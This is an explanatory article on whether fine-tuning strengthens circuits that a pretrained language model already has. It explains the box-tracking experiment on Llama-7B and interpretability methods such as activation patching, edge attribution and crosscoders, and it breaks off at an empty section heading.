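# Does fine-tuning strengthen circuits that a pretrained model already has?

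## The claim and the background it needs

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network after its main training, which is called pretraining. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and train it on a smaller body of data, for example to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. One hypothesis is that fine-tuning mostly selects and strengthens circuits (small pieces of computation) that the model already formed in pretraining, and builds little that is new.

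Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave Llama-7B, a language model from Meta, short puzzles about seven objects in seven lettered boxes. Each prompt lists what the boxes contain (the key is in Box D, the lamp is in Box M, and so on) and ends with "Box D contains the", which the model should complete with "key". Llama-7B got 66% of these puzzles right, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects. Two versions of the same model, fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic problems, got 82%, even though those problems contain no boxes. Prakash and colleagues argue that the tuned models got better at the method Llama-7B already used to keep track of objects, rather than learning a new one.

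The answer matters for safety because developers also use fine-tuning to suppress unwanted behaviour. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small transformers on artificial tasks until an earlier ability seemed to be gone, then found that a few more steps of training on the old data brought it back. If large models behave the same way, safety training may hide an ability without removing it. Prakash and colleagues are more hopeful. They conclude from their own result that where fine-tuning mainly enhances what a model already has, a carefully trained base model is less likely to acquire dangerous behaviour later. That conclusion no longer holds if fine-tuning can also build circuits the base model lacked.

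### How a transformer passes information along

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next as a running total, which they call the residual stream. Each layer takes the current vectors as input, computes something from them and adds the result back in. If $x_l$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, $A_l$ the layer's attention part and $M_l$ its MLP part, then

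$$x_{l+1} = x_l + A_l(x_l) + M_l(x_l + A_l(x_l))$$

After the last layer, a matrix turns the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A head moves information from one token's vector to another's, and nothing else in the network does this. For the token at position $i$, the head computes a set of weights $a_{ij}$ over the tokens $j$ up to that point and adds to the stream

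$$h_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Two other matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine the weights $a_{ij}$, and so where the head gets its information. $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies and in what form the copy enters the stream. Training can change either pair without changing the other. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each token's vector separately, so it cannot move information between tokens. In the box puzzle, one or more heads therefore have to carry "key" from the start of the prompt to the end, though MLP layers can transform the information along the way.

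Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so its output stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. For example, a head in layer 3 can feed a head in layer 20 directly.

### Circuits and subnetworks

This additive design lets researchers draw the network as a computational graph. A node is one part of the network, usually an attention head or an MLP layer. An edge is the contribution that one node's output makes to a later node's input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can also choose finer nodes, such as single neurons or a separate node for each head at every token position. Their graph of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has about 32,000 edges.

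An edge in a transformer runs through the residual stream and has no weight of its own. Its strength depends on how the earlier node's output matrices align with the later node's input matrices, and on the signal passing through. Training can therefore change an edge by altering the earlier node, the later node or something further upstream.

A circuit is a small subgraph of a model that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when researchers ablate the rest. Ablating a part means replacing its output with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average output over many prompts. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a much-cited circuit in GPT-2 small. The prompt says that Mary and John went to a store and ends with John giving a drink to someone unnamed, and the model completes it with "Mary". The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention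 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others shift attention away from that name, and a last group copies the remaining name.

A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the full model's task performance it achieves on its own. Activation patching replaces the output of a part of the model with that part's output from another run, typically on a different prompt, and measures the effect on the answer.

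Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer running while they ablated attention heads, and Prakash and colleagues did the same in the box task, so the circuits they found consist only of attention heads. Comparing such circuits before and after fine-tuning will reveal a change inside an MLP layer only as far as it affects what the heads do.

A subnetwork is easy to confuse with a circuit, but it is a set of individual weights, such as those that training changed or those that a mask (a list of ones and zeros, one for each weight) kept. A single head in GPT-2 small has close to 200,000 weights, so a circuit of 26 heads includes about five million. A subnetwork might consist of a few weights in every head of the model. If fine-tuning changes only a small fraction of the weights, that alone doesn't show what happened to the circuits. The scattered changes may leave every head working as before,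 or they may redirect one important head to different tokens.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Every kind of training discussed here uses gradient descent. A loss function measures how bad the model's output is, and the training program works out, for each weight $w$, how the loss $L$ would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

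$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In pretraining the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token of ordinary text, and the weights start from random values. The result is the base model. Fine-tuning starts from the weights that pretraining left behind, often with a learning rate that Jain and colleagues put at one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining one.

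Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to produce example answers, usually with the same next-token loss. Ordinary SFT can change every weight, but LoRA restricts the changes. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method, which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a low-rank matrix to add to each weight matrix. A layer that computed $Wx$ now computes $Wx + BAx$, where $A$ and $B$ are both thin. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the usual recipe, in which $B$ starts at zero, so the model is initially unchanged, and $BA$ is added to $W$ permanently when training ends. One of the two arithmetic-tuned models in the box experiment was trained with LoRA and the other without it, and their scores were the same.

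Some fine-tuning methods train on judgements about answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning has the model write answers, scores them with a reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. It can only reinforce answers that the model already gives sometimes. When the reward reflects human preferences, developers first train a separate reward model on those preferences, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. When a program checks the answers, as it can in mathematics, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

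Developers often use these methods in sequence. Tulu-3, one of the models that *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) examines, began as the base model Llama-3.1-8B and went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The starting checkpoint for RLVR was therefore the DPO model, not the base model. Because SFT can create a circuit that is then present before RL, anyone who claims that a circuit "was already there" has to specify which training stage it came before.

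### Where the idea came from

Circuits research began with image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how a vision network builds curve detectors from simpler line detectors, and they called such an arrangement a circuit. The nodes in their circuits were features, which are meaningful directions in a layer's activity, whereas later work on language models mostly uses whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes. This difference matters when a paper reports that a circuit has stayed the same, because one head can take part in several features. Olah and colleagues also speculated that analogous circuits form across models and tasks, which they called universality. If they are right, a broadly pretrained network should already contain components that later training can use.

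The picture of learning as a search also comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018), which showed that randomly initialized networks contain small subnetworks that can match the full network when trained alone from their original starting values. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, while noting that they had not tested it, that gradient descent finds and trains such well-initialized weights. The hypothesis about fine-tuning extends this idea from random weights to pretrained ones and from subnetworks to circuits, but neither step follows from the original result. The subnetworks are also only easy to train, whereas a circuit in a base model is supposed to work already.

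### Four claims that can fail

Some versions of the hypothesis would be true whatever fine-tuning did. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) splits the output of every layer in a tuned model into what the base model's layer would have produced from the same input and a remainder, which it attributes to fine-tuning. The split is exact, and the paper uses it to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a particular answer. But any two models of the same shape can be related by the same kind of sum, so writing a tuned model as the base model plus a remainder doesn't show whether the remainder strengthens an old circuit or is a new one.

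The hypothesis says more than that, and it breaks into four claims:

1. The circuit exists before fine-tuning.
2. The tuned model's gain on the task depends causally on that circuit.
3. No part of the model takes on a new function.
4. Training proceeds by amplifying the circuit.

The claims of causal dependence and amplification both assume that the circuit existed before fine-tuning. Otherwise, one claim can be true without another. An old circuit may survive fine-tuning unchanged while a new one produces the behavior. Or the parts may all keep their functions but combine into a circuit that the base model did not have.

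The claim that the base model already has the circuit is weaker if researchers test the parts of the tuned model's circuit in the base model and find that they reproduce no more of the task than a random selection of parts would. But the test has to use prompts suited to the base model. Gupta and colleagues found that four of six base models could barely answer multiple-choice questions in a chat format, although base models can process the same questions as plain text. A circuit that seems to be missing may therefore be present but inactive under the wrong kind of prompt.

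Causal dependence means that the accuracy gained through fine-tuning depends on the circuit. In the box puzzles, accuracy rose from 66% to 82%, but the circuit could still produce the original 66% without contributing to the extra 16 points. The direct test is to make the circuit's parts in the tuned model behave as they did in the base model. If accuracy stays at 82%, the claim is false. Ablating the parts is less reliable because other heads may take over their function. In GPT-2 small, for example, some heads copy names only when a researcher has ablated the heads that normally do so.

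A head that carried an object's position before fine-tuning and its name afterwards would refute the claim about functions. Recruitment is harder to judge. Suppose a head that was inactive on the task starts doing what neighbouring heads already did. Strictly, that head has a new function, but in a looser sense nothing is new, because the model as a whole performs the same functions as before. The hypothesis that fine-tuning creates no new methods requires only the looser sense.

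Amplification concerns how the model changes during fine-tuning, so comparing the model before and after cannot establish it. Researchers have to save checkpoints during training and measure the circuit's effect in each. If accuracy rises while that effect stays flat or falls, amplification is not driving the learning, even if the circuit is strong again at the end.

### Strengthening, switching, rewiring

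There are three competing views on these claims. The strengthening view is that the same parts do the same job after fine-tuning, with a larger or more accurate effect. Prakash and colleagues interpret the box experiment this way. The switching view is that fine-tuning changes when the model uses an existing circuit but leaves the circuit much the same. Jain and colleagues gave an early version, in which fine-tuning adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability. Gupta and colleagues have made the most recent case for this view, though they find that training also changes how strongly the circuit acts. The rewiring view is that fine-tuning changes the connections between parts so that the model carries out a different computation.

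Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide the main support for rewiring in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They trained models on mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly, and found that edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. They also object that some of the earlier evidence comes from tasks the model had almost mastered, such as the puzzle about Mary and John, where GPT-2 scores about 98% before fine-tuning and there is little left to build. That objection doesn't apply to the box puzzles, since Llama-7B got a third of them wrong. They object to that experiment because its training data were general and unrelated to the task. A model that has never practised on box puzzles may have had no way to improve except through the circuits it already had.

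## How circuits are found and compared before and after fine-tuning

The experiments behind the strengthening and rewiring views used different tools. Prakash and colleagues patched the paths between attention heads to look for the ones involved in the box puzzles, while Wang and colleagues used gradients to score edges for the mathematical tasks. This difference could explain part of their disagreement about fine-tuning.

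### Activation patching and path patching

Most of these methods build on activation patching, which needs prompts in pairs. A clean prompt produces the behaviour under study. A corrupted prompt has the same form but lacks the information that leads to the answer. In the puzzle about Mary and John, the corrupted prompt can replace the second "John" with "Sally", which leaves GPT-2 with little reason to prefer Mary to John. The researcher also picks a metric, often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The experiment then has three steps:

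1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every part.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, but replace one part's output with the stored one.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual and record how far the metric moves.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the effect of an activation $e$ as

$$\left| L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(e = e_{\text{corr}})) - L(x_{\text{clean}}) \right|$$

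where $L$ is a loss, such as the metric with its sign reversed, and "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets by hand.

Noising puts a part's corrupted output into a clean run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it as a test of whether the part is necessary. The reverse experiment puts a part's clean output into a corrupted run to test whether that part is sufficient to restore the answer. The two tests can give different results. For example, if either of two heads can copy the name on its own, noising one of them leaves the answer unchanged, but restoring either one brings the answer back.

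The result also depends on the replacement value. Setting an output to zero can give later layers inputs they never normally receive. In their work on GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues instead used averages over prompts with three unrelated names. Such an average preserves the information that a name is at this position, but not which name it is. Averages over the original puzzles would also have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which the circuit relies on. For the same reason, a researcher who corrupts a sum by changing plus to minus will mainly find parts that depend on the operator. Parts that depend only on the numbers give the same output on both prompts, so replacing that output has no effect.

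Patching a head's output changes every later part that reads it, so the result doesn't show which route the effect took. Path patching limits the change to one route. Wang and colleagues sent a head's corrupted output to a chosen receiver, such as a later head or the logits, and kept the other heads' outputs clean. They first found the heads that write directly to the logits, then the heads that feed those, and so on back towards the input.

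Prakash and colleagues followed the same procedure in the box puzzles. They scored each path by $(p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{org}})/p_{\text{org}}$, where $p_{\text{patch}}$ and $p_{\text{org}}$ are the probabilities of the correct object with and without the patch. If the patch lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, the score is −0.5. At each step they added the paths with the most negative scores, ending with 90 heads in four groups. The scores rank the heads but have no natural cutoff, so the size of the circuit was partly the researchers' choice.

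Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. The researcher names the paths that supposedly matter and feeds the original prompt into those alone, while every other path receives a different prompt. If the claim is right, the output stays the same. They measure success by

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{AUE}}{\text{ATE}}$$

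AUE is the average change in output when only the named paths receive the original prompt, and ATE is the average change when no path does. Induction heads continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. By these measures, the simplest account of how these heads get their inputs in a two-layer model explained 28.2% of their effect, and adding more paths raised that to 48.6%. The simple account included the right heads but was far from a full description.

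### Removing edges one at a time

Manual path patching takes a lot of time. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph $G$ as the candidate circuit $H$ and works from the output back to the input. At each node it takes the incoming edges in turn, gives each one its corrupted value and compares the model's predictions with those of the full model. The comparison uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. ACDC deletes the edge for good if

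$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $H_{\text{new}}$ is the candidate without that edge. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. In a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had already found all 68.

Because ACDC's deletions are permanent, the order in which it tests edges can affect the circuit it finds. Suppose either of two edges can carry the same signal. ACDC deletes the first one it tests, because the second still works, and then has to keep the second. Two models with the same redundant pair could end up with different circuits if their scores differ slightly. ACDC also takes a lot of compute, because it needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests, and a study of fine-tuning has to repeat the whole search at each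 checkpoint.

### Estimating the effect with gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. Two forward passes (one on each prompt) and one backward pass, which computes gradients, cover every edge in the graph. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt $s$. The score is the size of the change multiplied by the slope at the starting point. The researcher then sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top ones.

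EAP scores are rough because they use the slope at one point to estimate the effect of a large change. In a small model that writes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the scores matched true patching effects only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$). Ranking edges by these scores still recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

EAP does worst on a saturated edge, where the signal is already so strong that a small change doesn't affect the loss. Suppose an edge's activation $e$ is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the loss is $\max(0, 1 - e)$. Corrupting the edge raises the loss from 0 to 1, so the true effect is 1. But the gradient at the clean value is 0, so EAP scores the edge $(0 - 2) \times 0 = 0$. EAP also scores every edge 0 if the loss is the KL divergence from the unpatched model, because that divergence is at its minimum before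 any patch, and its gradient there is 0.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, solved this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), gives the edge from $u$ to $v$ the score

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

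- $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, as before.
- $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, meaning the vectors that enter the first layer.
- $m$ is the number of steps between the prompts, and $k$ counts them.
- The fraction after the sum is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$, while the model runs on the blend of the two prompts at step $k$.

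From 0 to 2, the loss in the example has slope −1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is −0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of −2 gives 1, the true effect. With the five steps that Hanna and colleagues use, the gradients are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is −0.4, so the score is 0.8, which is slightly low but far from zero.

The example assumes that the edge's activation moves in a straight line as the prompts blend. In a real model it may not, because EAP-IG blends the input embeddings and every layer between them and the edge can bend the path, so the scores are still estimates.

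Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. In subject-verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), EAP's circuits reproduced none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 edges. EAP undervalued an essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which EAP-IG found. On the Mary-and-John puzzle, though, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from true patching scores quickly passed 80%.

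Wang and colleagues used EAP-IG with five steps at every checkpoint of their mathematical fine-tuning and kept 5% of the edges each time.

### Learning which parts to keep

Any method that scores edges separately can miss edges that matter only in combination. An alternative is to learn the whole selection together. To run a circuit alone, Hanna and colleagues give each node $v$ the input

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e \, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u$$

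where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run and $i_e$ is 1 for edges inside the circuit and 0 for those outside. A learned mask lets $i_e$ take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. Gradient descent adjusts all the values together while the model's own weights stay fixed, and a penalty pushes towards keeping few parts. At the end the researcher rounds each value to 0 or 1.

Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier mask method that selects nodes. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) introduced a version that selects edges. It scales to CodeLlama-13B, a coding model with 13 billion parameters, but that run used 32 high-end GPUs. Circuits in large models can still have hundreds of edges, too many to work out the algorithm without further experiments.

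Desiderata-based component masking (DCM) also learns a mask, but uses it to find parts that carry a particular kind of information. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023) introduced the method, and Prakash and colleagues used it to find out what their heads do. Each test case consists of an original prompt, an altered prompt, and the answer the model should give if the heads carry that information.

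Suppose the original prompt puts the document in Box X, the pot in Box Y and the cross in Box Z, then asks about Box X. The altered prompt puts the book in Box A, the cup in Box B and the computer in Box C, then asks about Box C. The researcher copies some heads' outputs from the altered run into the original one. The model should then answer "computer" if these heads carry the object itself, or "cross", the third object in the original prompt, if they carry the object's position. DCM trains a mask to select the heads that make "cross" as likely as possible, and it trains separate masks to find heads that carry the object or the box label.

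The three masks give the most direct evidence in the box experiment of what the heads do, but the researcher has to think of the candidate functions beforehand. In Llama-7B's circuit before pruning, one group of five heads responded to none of the masks, so Prakash and colleagues had to name it from its attention patterns.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Once a circuit is found, researchers check it against the full model. Write $F(M)$ for the model's score on the task and $F(C)$ for the circuit's score when it runs alone. Prakash and colleagues define faithfulness as $F(C)/F(M)$, with accuracy as the score. Hanna and colleagues also subtract a floor:

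$$\frac{F(C) - F_0}{F(M) - F_0}$$

where $F_0$ is the full model's score on corrupted inputs. Wang and colleagues, in the mathematical tasks, use

$$\left(1 - \frac{|F(M) - F(C)|}{F(M)}\right) \times 100\%$$

which also marks a circuit down if it does better than the model.

The floor matters most when a model is bad at the task, as base models often are before fine-tuning. Suppose a model gets 30% on questions with four options and its circuit gets 25%, which is no better than guessing. The circuit's score is 83% of the model's, but subtracting a floor of 25% from both scores gives a faithfulness of zero. A high ratio without a floor is therefore poor evidence that a weak base model's circuit does any of the task. If the metric compares the circuit's predictions with the full model's, the circuit can also score well by reproducing the model's mistakes.

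A faithful circuit may also leave out parts that the model uses. In their work on GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues therefore asked for completeness: the circuit should contain every node that takes part in the task. To test it, they remove the same parts $K$ from the circuit and from the full model and check that the two still behave alike:

$$F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K) \quad \text{for any set of parts } K$$

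In the earlier example, two heads can each copy the name. A circuit that includes only one of them is faithful, but if that head is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still copies the name using the other head. Researchers can't test every possible set $K$ of components to remove, so they sample some, and Hanna and colleagues note that it's unclear how to choose them sensibly.

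Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit contains nothing it could do without. Prakash and colleagues measure the contribution of a head $v$ as

$$\frac{F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))}{F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))}$$

The method uses the set $K$ because a redundant head may look useless until its substitutes are removed. Dropping heads that contributed less than 1% cut the circuit from 90 heads to 72. The method is designed to keep only heads that help with the task, so it leaves out heads that work against the right answer. Fine-tuning could improve a model by weakening such heads, and a comparison of these circuits would not show that change directly.

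### Comparing circuits by overlap

The simplest way to compare a circuit before and after fine-tuning is to count shared parts. Jaccard similarity divides the number of parts in both circuits by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In the mathematical tasks, Wang and colleagues compare circuits found on slightly altered data by dividing the number of edges two circuits share by the number of distinct edges across both. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 have a similarity of 60/140, or 0.43. To track how a circuit changes during training, they count the nodes or edges that enter or leave it between neighbouring checkpoints, so an edge that leaves and returns counts twice. They then average these counts over checkpoints and divide by the number of nodes or edges in the initial circuit.

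Node and edge figures are hard to compare. A node usually stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so some edges can change without changing the set of nodes. When Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small, node similarity was at least 0.25 for every pair, while edge similarity was often between 0.05 and 0.15. Edges are the more sensitive measure, but one would expect almost any disturbance to change edges more than nodes.

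Overlap is also a poor measure of function. In the same experiment, the circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category had a node similarity of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. A single overlap figure can't show this asymmetry, so Hanna and colleagues recommend running each circuit on the other's task.

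Counting also treats an edge that barely made the cut like the most important edge in the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, use the size of each edge's effect instead. Their Circuit Distance adds up the changes over all edges:

$$CD = \sum_{(i,j)} \left| I_{ij}^{\theta} - I_{ij}^{\theta'} \right|$$

where $I_{ij}^{\theta}$ is the measured effect of the edge from part $i$ to part $j$ in the model with weights $\theta$. They take a large distance as a sign that the task has moved to other components. But if fine-tuning doubled the effect of every edge in an otherwise unchanged circuit, the distance would also be large, and that would be strengthening in its purest form. They pair it with Circuit Stability, the rank correlation between edge effects measured on two random samples of the data. That figure describes one checkpoint at a time, so it cannot separate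 the two cases either.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, score every edge before and after RL fine-tuning rather than isolating a circuit. They use a version of EAP that compares each signal with zero, then compare the average strength and spread of the scores. They include only questions that both models answer correctly, which makes the comparison fairer but excludes questions where RL changed whether the answer was correct. Averages over the whole graph also don't show whether the same edges are strong before and after.

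### Moving parts between models

Experiments that intervene in both models give stronger evidence. The simplest takes the list of parts in the base model's circuit and ablates everything except those parts in the tuned model. The tuned model keeps its own weights, so only the list comes from the base model. Prakash and colleagues did this with the 72 heads in Llama-7B's circuit and recovered 88% to 97% of the tuned models' accuracy. Random circuits with the same number of heads at each token position got almost nothing right.

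A high score shows that the old heads are sufficient for most of the tuned model's performance. It doesn't show that they have the same function as before, or that they produce the improvement. In the two arithmetic-tuned models, the transferred circuit got 73% and 72% of the puzzles right, compared with 82% for the full models, so some of the improvement depends on other heads. The test can also fail for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports negative faithfulness for circuits moved between variants of a task within one model.

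To find where the gain comes from, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching (CMAP). The researcher runs both models on the same prompt and copies the outputs of selected heads from the tuned model into the base model. If the base model's accuracy rises to the tuned level, these outputs are sufficient for the gain. The rise also shows that later layers of the base model can use the tuned model's signals, which they might not be able to do if fine-tuning had changed how the model encodes them.

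CMAP is less informative for heads near the output. In the box puzzles, the last group of heads retrieves the object and writes it into the stream from which the model computes its answer. Copying these heads' output into the base model is close to copying the answer, so it would help the base model no matter how the tuned model found the answer. Patching earlier heads, such as those that pass on the object's position, is a stricter test. Prakash and colleagues also patched only from the tuned model into the base model, while the direct test of causal dependence is to patch from the base model into the tuned one.

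An attention head's activations depend on both its weights and its input, and copying weights between models can help separate the two. Gupta and colleagues study why models switch to a wrong multiple-choice answer when the prompt hints at it, for example with "I think the answer is B". They copied the base model's query and output weights for the responsible heads into the tuned model. If fine-tuning had stored the change in those weights, this should have moved the tuned model back towards the base model's behaviour, but it barely did. To check that copying weights can change behaviour at all, they put the early layers of a fine-tuned model into the base model, and this changed how often the base model followed hints.

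The null result rules out the copied weights as the source of the difference. But a copied head still receives its input from the tuned model's other layers, so changes in those layers may make the head behave differently after fine-tuning.

Gupta and colleagues also swapped attention patterns (the weights $a_{ij}$) between checkpoints. They ran one checkpoint with the patterns that another checkpoint, the donor, produced on the same prompt, and left everything else alone. They report the fraction of the difference between the checkpoints that the swap moves:

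$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{swap}} - \Delta_{\text{own}}}{\Delta_{\text{donor}} - \Delta_{\text{own}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is how much a hint raises the probability of the wrong option. If hints add 0.20 in one checkpoint and 0.30 in the donor, and the swap moves the first to 0.27, then $M$ is 0.7.

Any large intervention may disturb behaviour, so the researchers compared swaps in six chosen layers with swaps in random sets of six. In one model, some random sets also moved most of the difference. These sets contained a layer with an important head later in the circuit. When the researchers excluded that layer, the chosen layers and the layers of the heads that read the hint, all 20 new random sets in each model stayed below 0.3. They noticed the problem only after running the first controls, but specified the second set before running it. The swap locates a difference in where heads attend, separately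 from what they copy. Like weight copying, it does not identify which weights changed, because earlier layers also shape attention patterns.

### Comparing learned features

Heads and MLP layers are large units, and fine-tuning can change the concepts a layer represents while the circuit diagram stays the same. Crosscoders look for such changes. A crosscoder is a separate small network that learns a dictionary of features for two models at once. It describes the base model's activation $h^b$ and the tuned model's activation $h^t$ on the same text as

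$$h^b \approx \sum_j f_j \, d_j^b \qquad h^t \approx \sum_j f_j \, d_j^t$$

leaving out constant terms. Feature $j$ has one strength $f_j$ for both models but a separate direction in each, $d_j^b$ and $d_j^t$. If both directions have a similar length, the models share the feature. If $d_j^b$ is close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the tuned model, which would count as evidence that fine-tuning built something new.

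That inference can be wrong. The original training method adds an L1 penalty to keep the number of active features small. For each feature, the penalty is proportional to the feature's strength times the combined length of its two directions. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traces two artefacts to this penalty.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose an active feature has strength 1 and its true length in the base model is $c$. The crosscoder learns the length $d$ that minimises $(c - d)^2 + \mu d$, where $\mu$ sets the size of the penalty. This gives $d = c - \mu/2$, or zero if $c$ is smaller than $\mu/2$. With $\mu = 0.4$, a concept with length 0.15 in the base model and 2 in the tuned model gets lengths of 0 and 1.8, so it looks new even though fine-tuning only made it stronger.

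The second artefact is splitting, in which a concept that both models have appears as two features, one that fine-tuning seems to have removed and another that it seems to have added. This can happen because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate features that each have a direction in only one model.

The proposed remedy replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text. BatchTopK does not penalize the length of a feature's vectors, and a concept split into two features takes up two of the limited places instead of one. It reduced both artefacts in a comparison of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with its chat version, which used a dictionary of 73,728 features for one middle layer. Even a reliable crosscoder compares only what the two models represent at the layers it covers, so they could share a feature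 there and use it differently in later layers.

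## The view that fine-tuning strengthens circuits already in the model

Prakash and colleagues conclude from the box puzzles that fine-tuning "enhances, rather than fundamentally alters, the mechanistic operation of the model". Later papers call much the same idea amplification or reuse.

### How Llama-7B keeps track of the boxes

The puzzles list each object before its box but ask about the box first, so the model can't answer by finding the same words earlier in the prompt and continuing from there. The circuit in Llama-7B has 72 heads in four groups, which work in sequence:

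1. Five Structure Readers act where the prompt first mentions Box D and collect information about that part of the list.
2. Twenty Position Detectors act on the letter "D" in the question. They take in this information and work out where in the list the right object stands.
3. Seven Position Transmitters carry that position to the last token of the prompt.
4. Forty Value Fetchers, also at the last token, use the position to find "key" in the list and copy it into the answer.

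Until the last step, the circuit carries something like "the first object in the list" rather than the key itself. Prakash and colleagues trained masks to test this, and found the object's identity in the output of all 40 Value Fetchers and its position in five of the seven Transmitters and 14 of the 20 Detectors.

When Prakash and colleagues ran these heads alone in the tuned models, faithfulness was 0.97 in Vicuna-7B, a model trained on conversations with users, and 0.89 and 0.88 in the arithmetic models, Goat-7B (trained with LoRA) and FLoat-7B (trained without it). The Vicuna-7B result shows that chat training left the circuit intact, but it is the least informative of the three because there was hardly any gain to explain. Vicuna-7B got 67% of the puzzles right, compared with 66% for Llama-7B. In Goat-7B, these heads alone account for seven of the 16 points gained.

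Those heads kept the same functions after fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues repeated the patching tests in the tuned models on the heads they had identified with the masks in Llama-7B. The Value Fetchers retrieved the object better than in Llama-7B in all three tuned models, by about 20% in Goat-7B. The position heads performed about as well as before in Vicuna-7B and Goat-7B, and better in FLoat-7B.

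Cross-model patching points to the same steps. When Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the Value Fetchers from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to the tuned model's level. This is weak evidence, because these heads are so near the output, but copying the output of the earlier Position Transmitters also raised accuracy substantially. Llama-7B's own later heads therefore found the right object more often when they received the tuned model's position signal. That signal must have improved while staying in a form that the base model could use. However, the copied outputs came from the tuned models' own circuits, which include many heads outside the original 72, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from improvements in the original heads and how much from the additional ones.

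### Whether added heads count as strengthening

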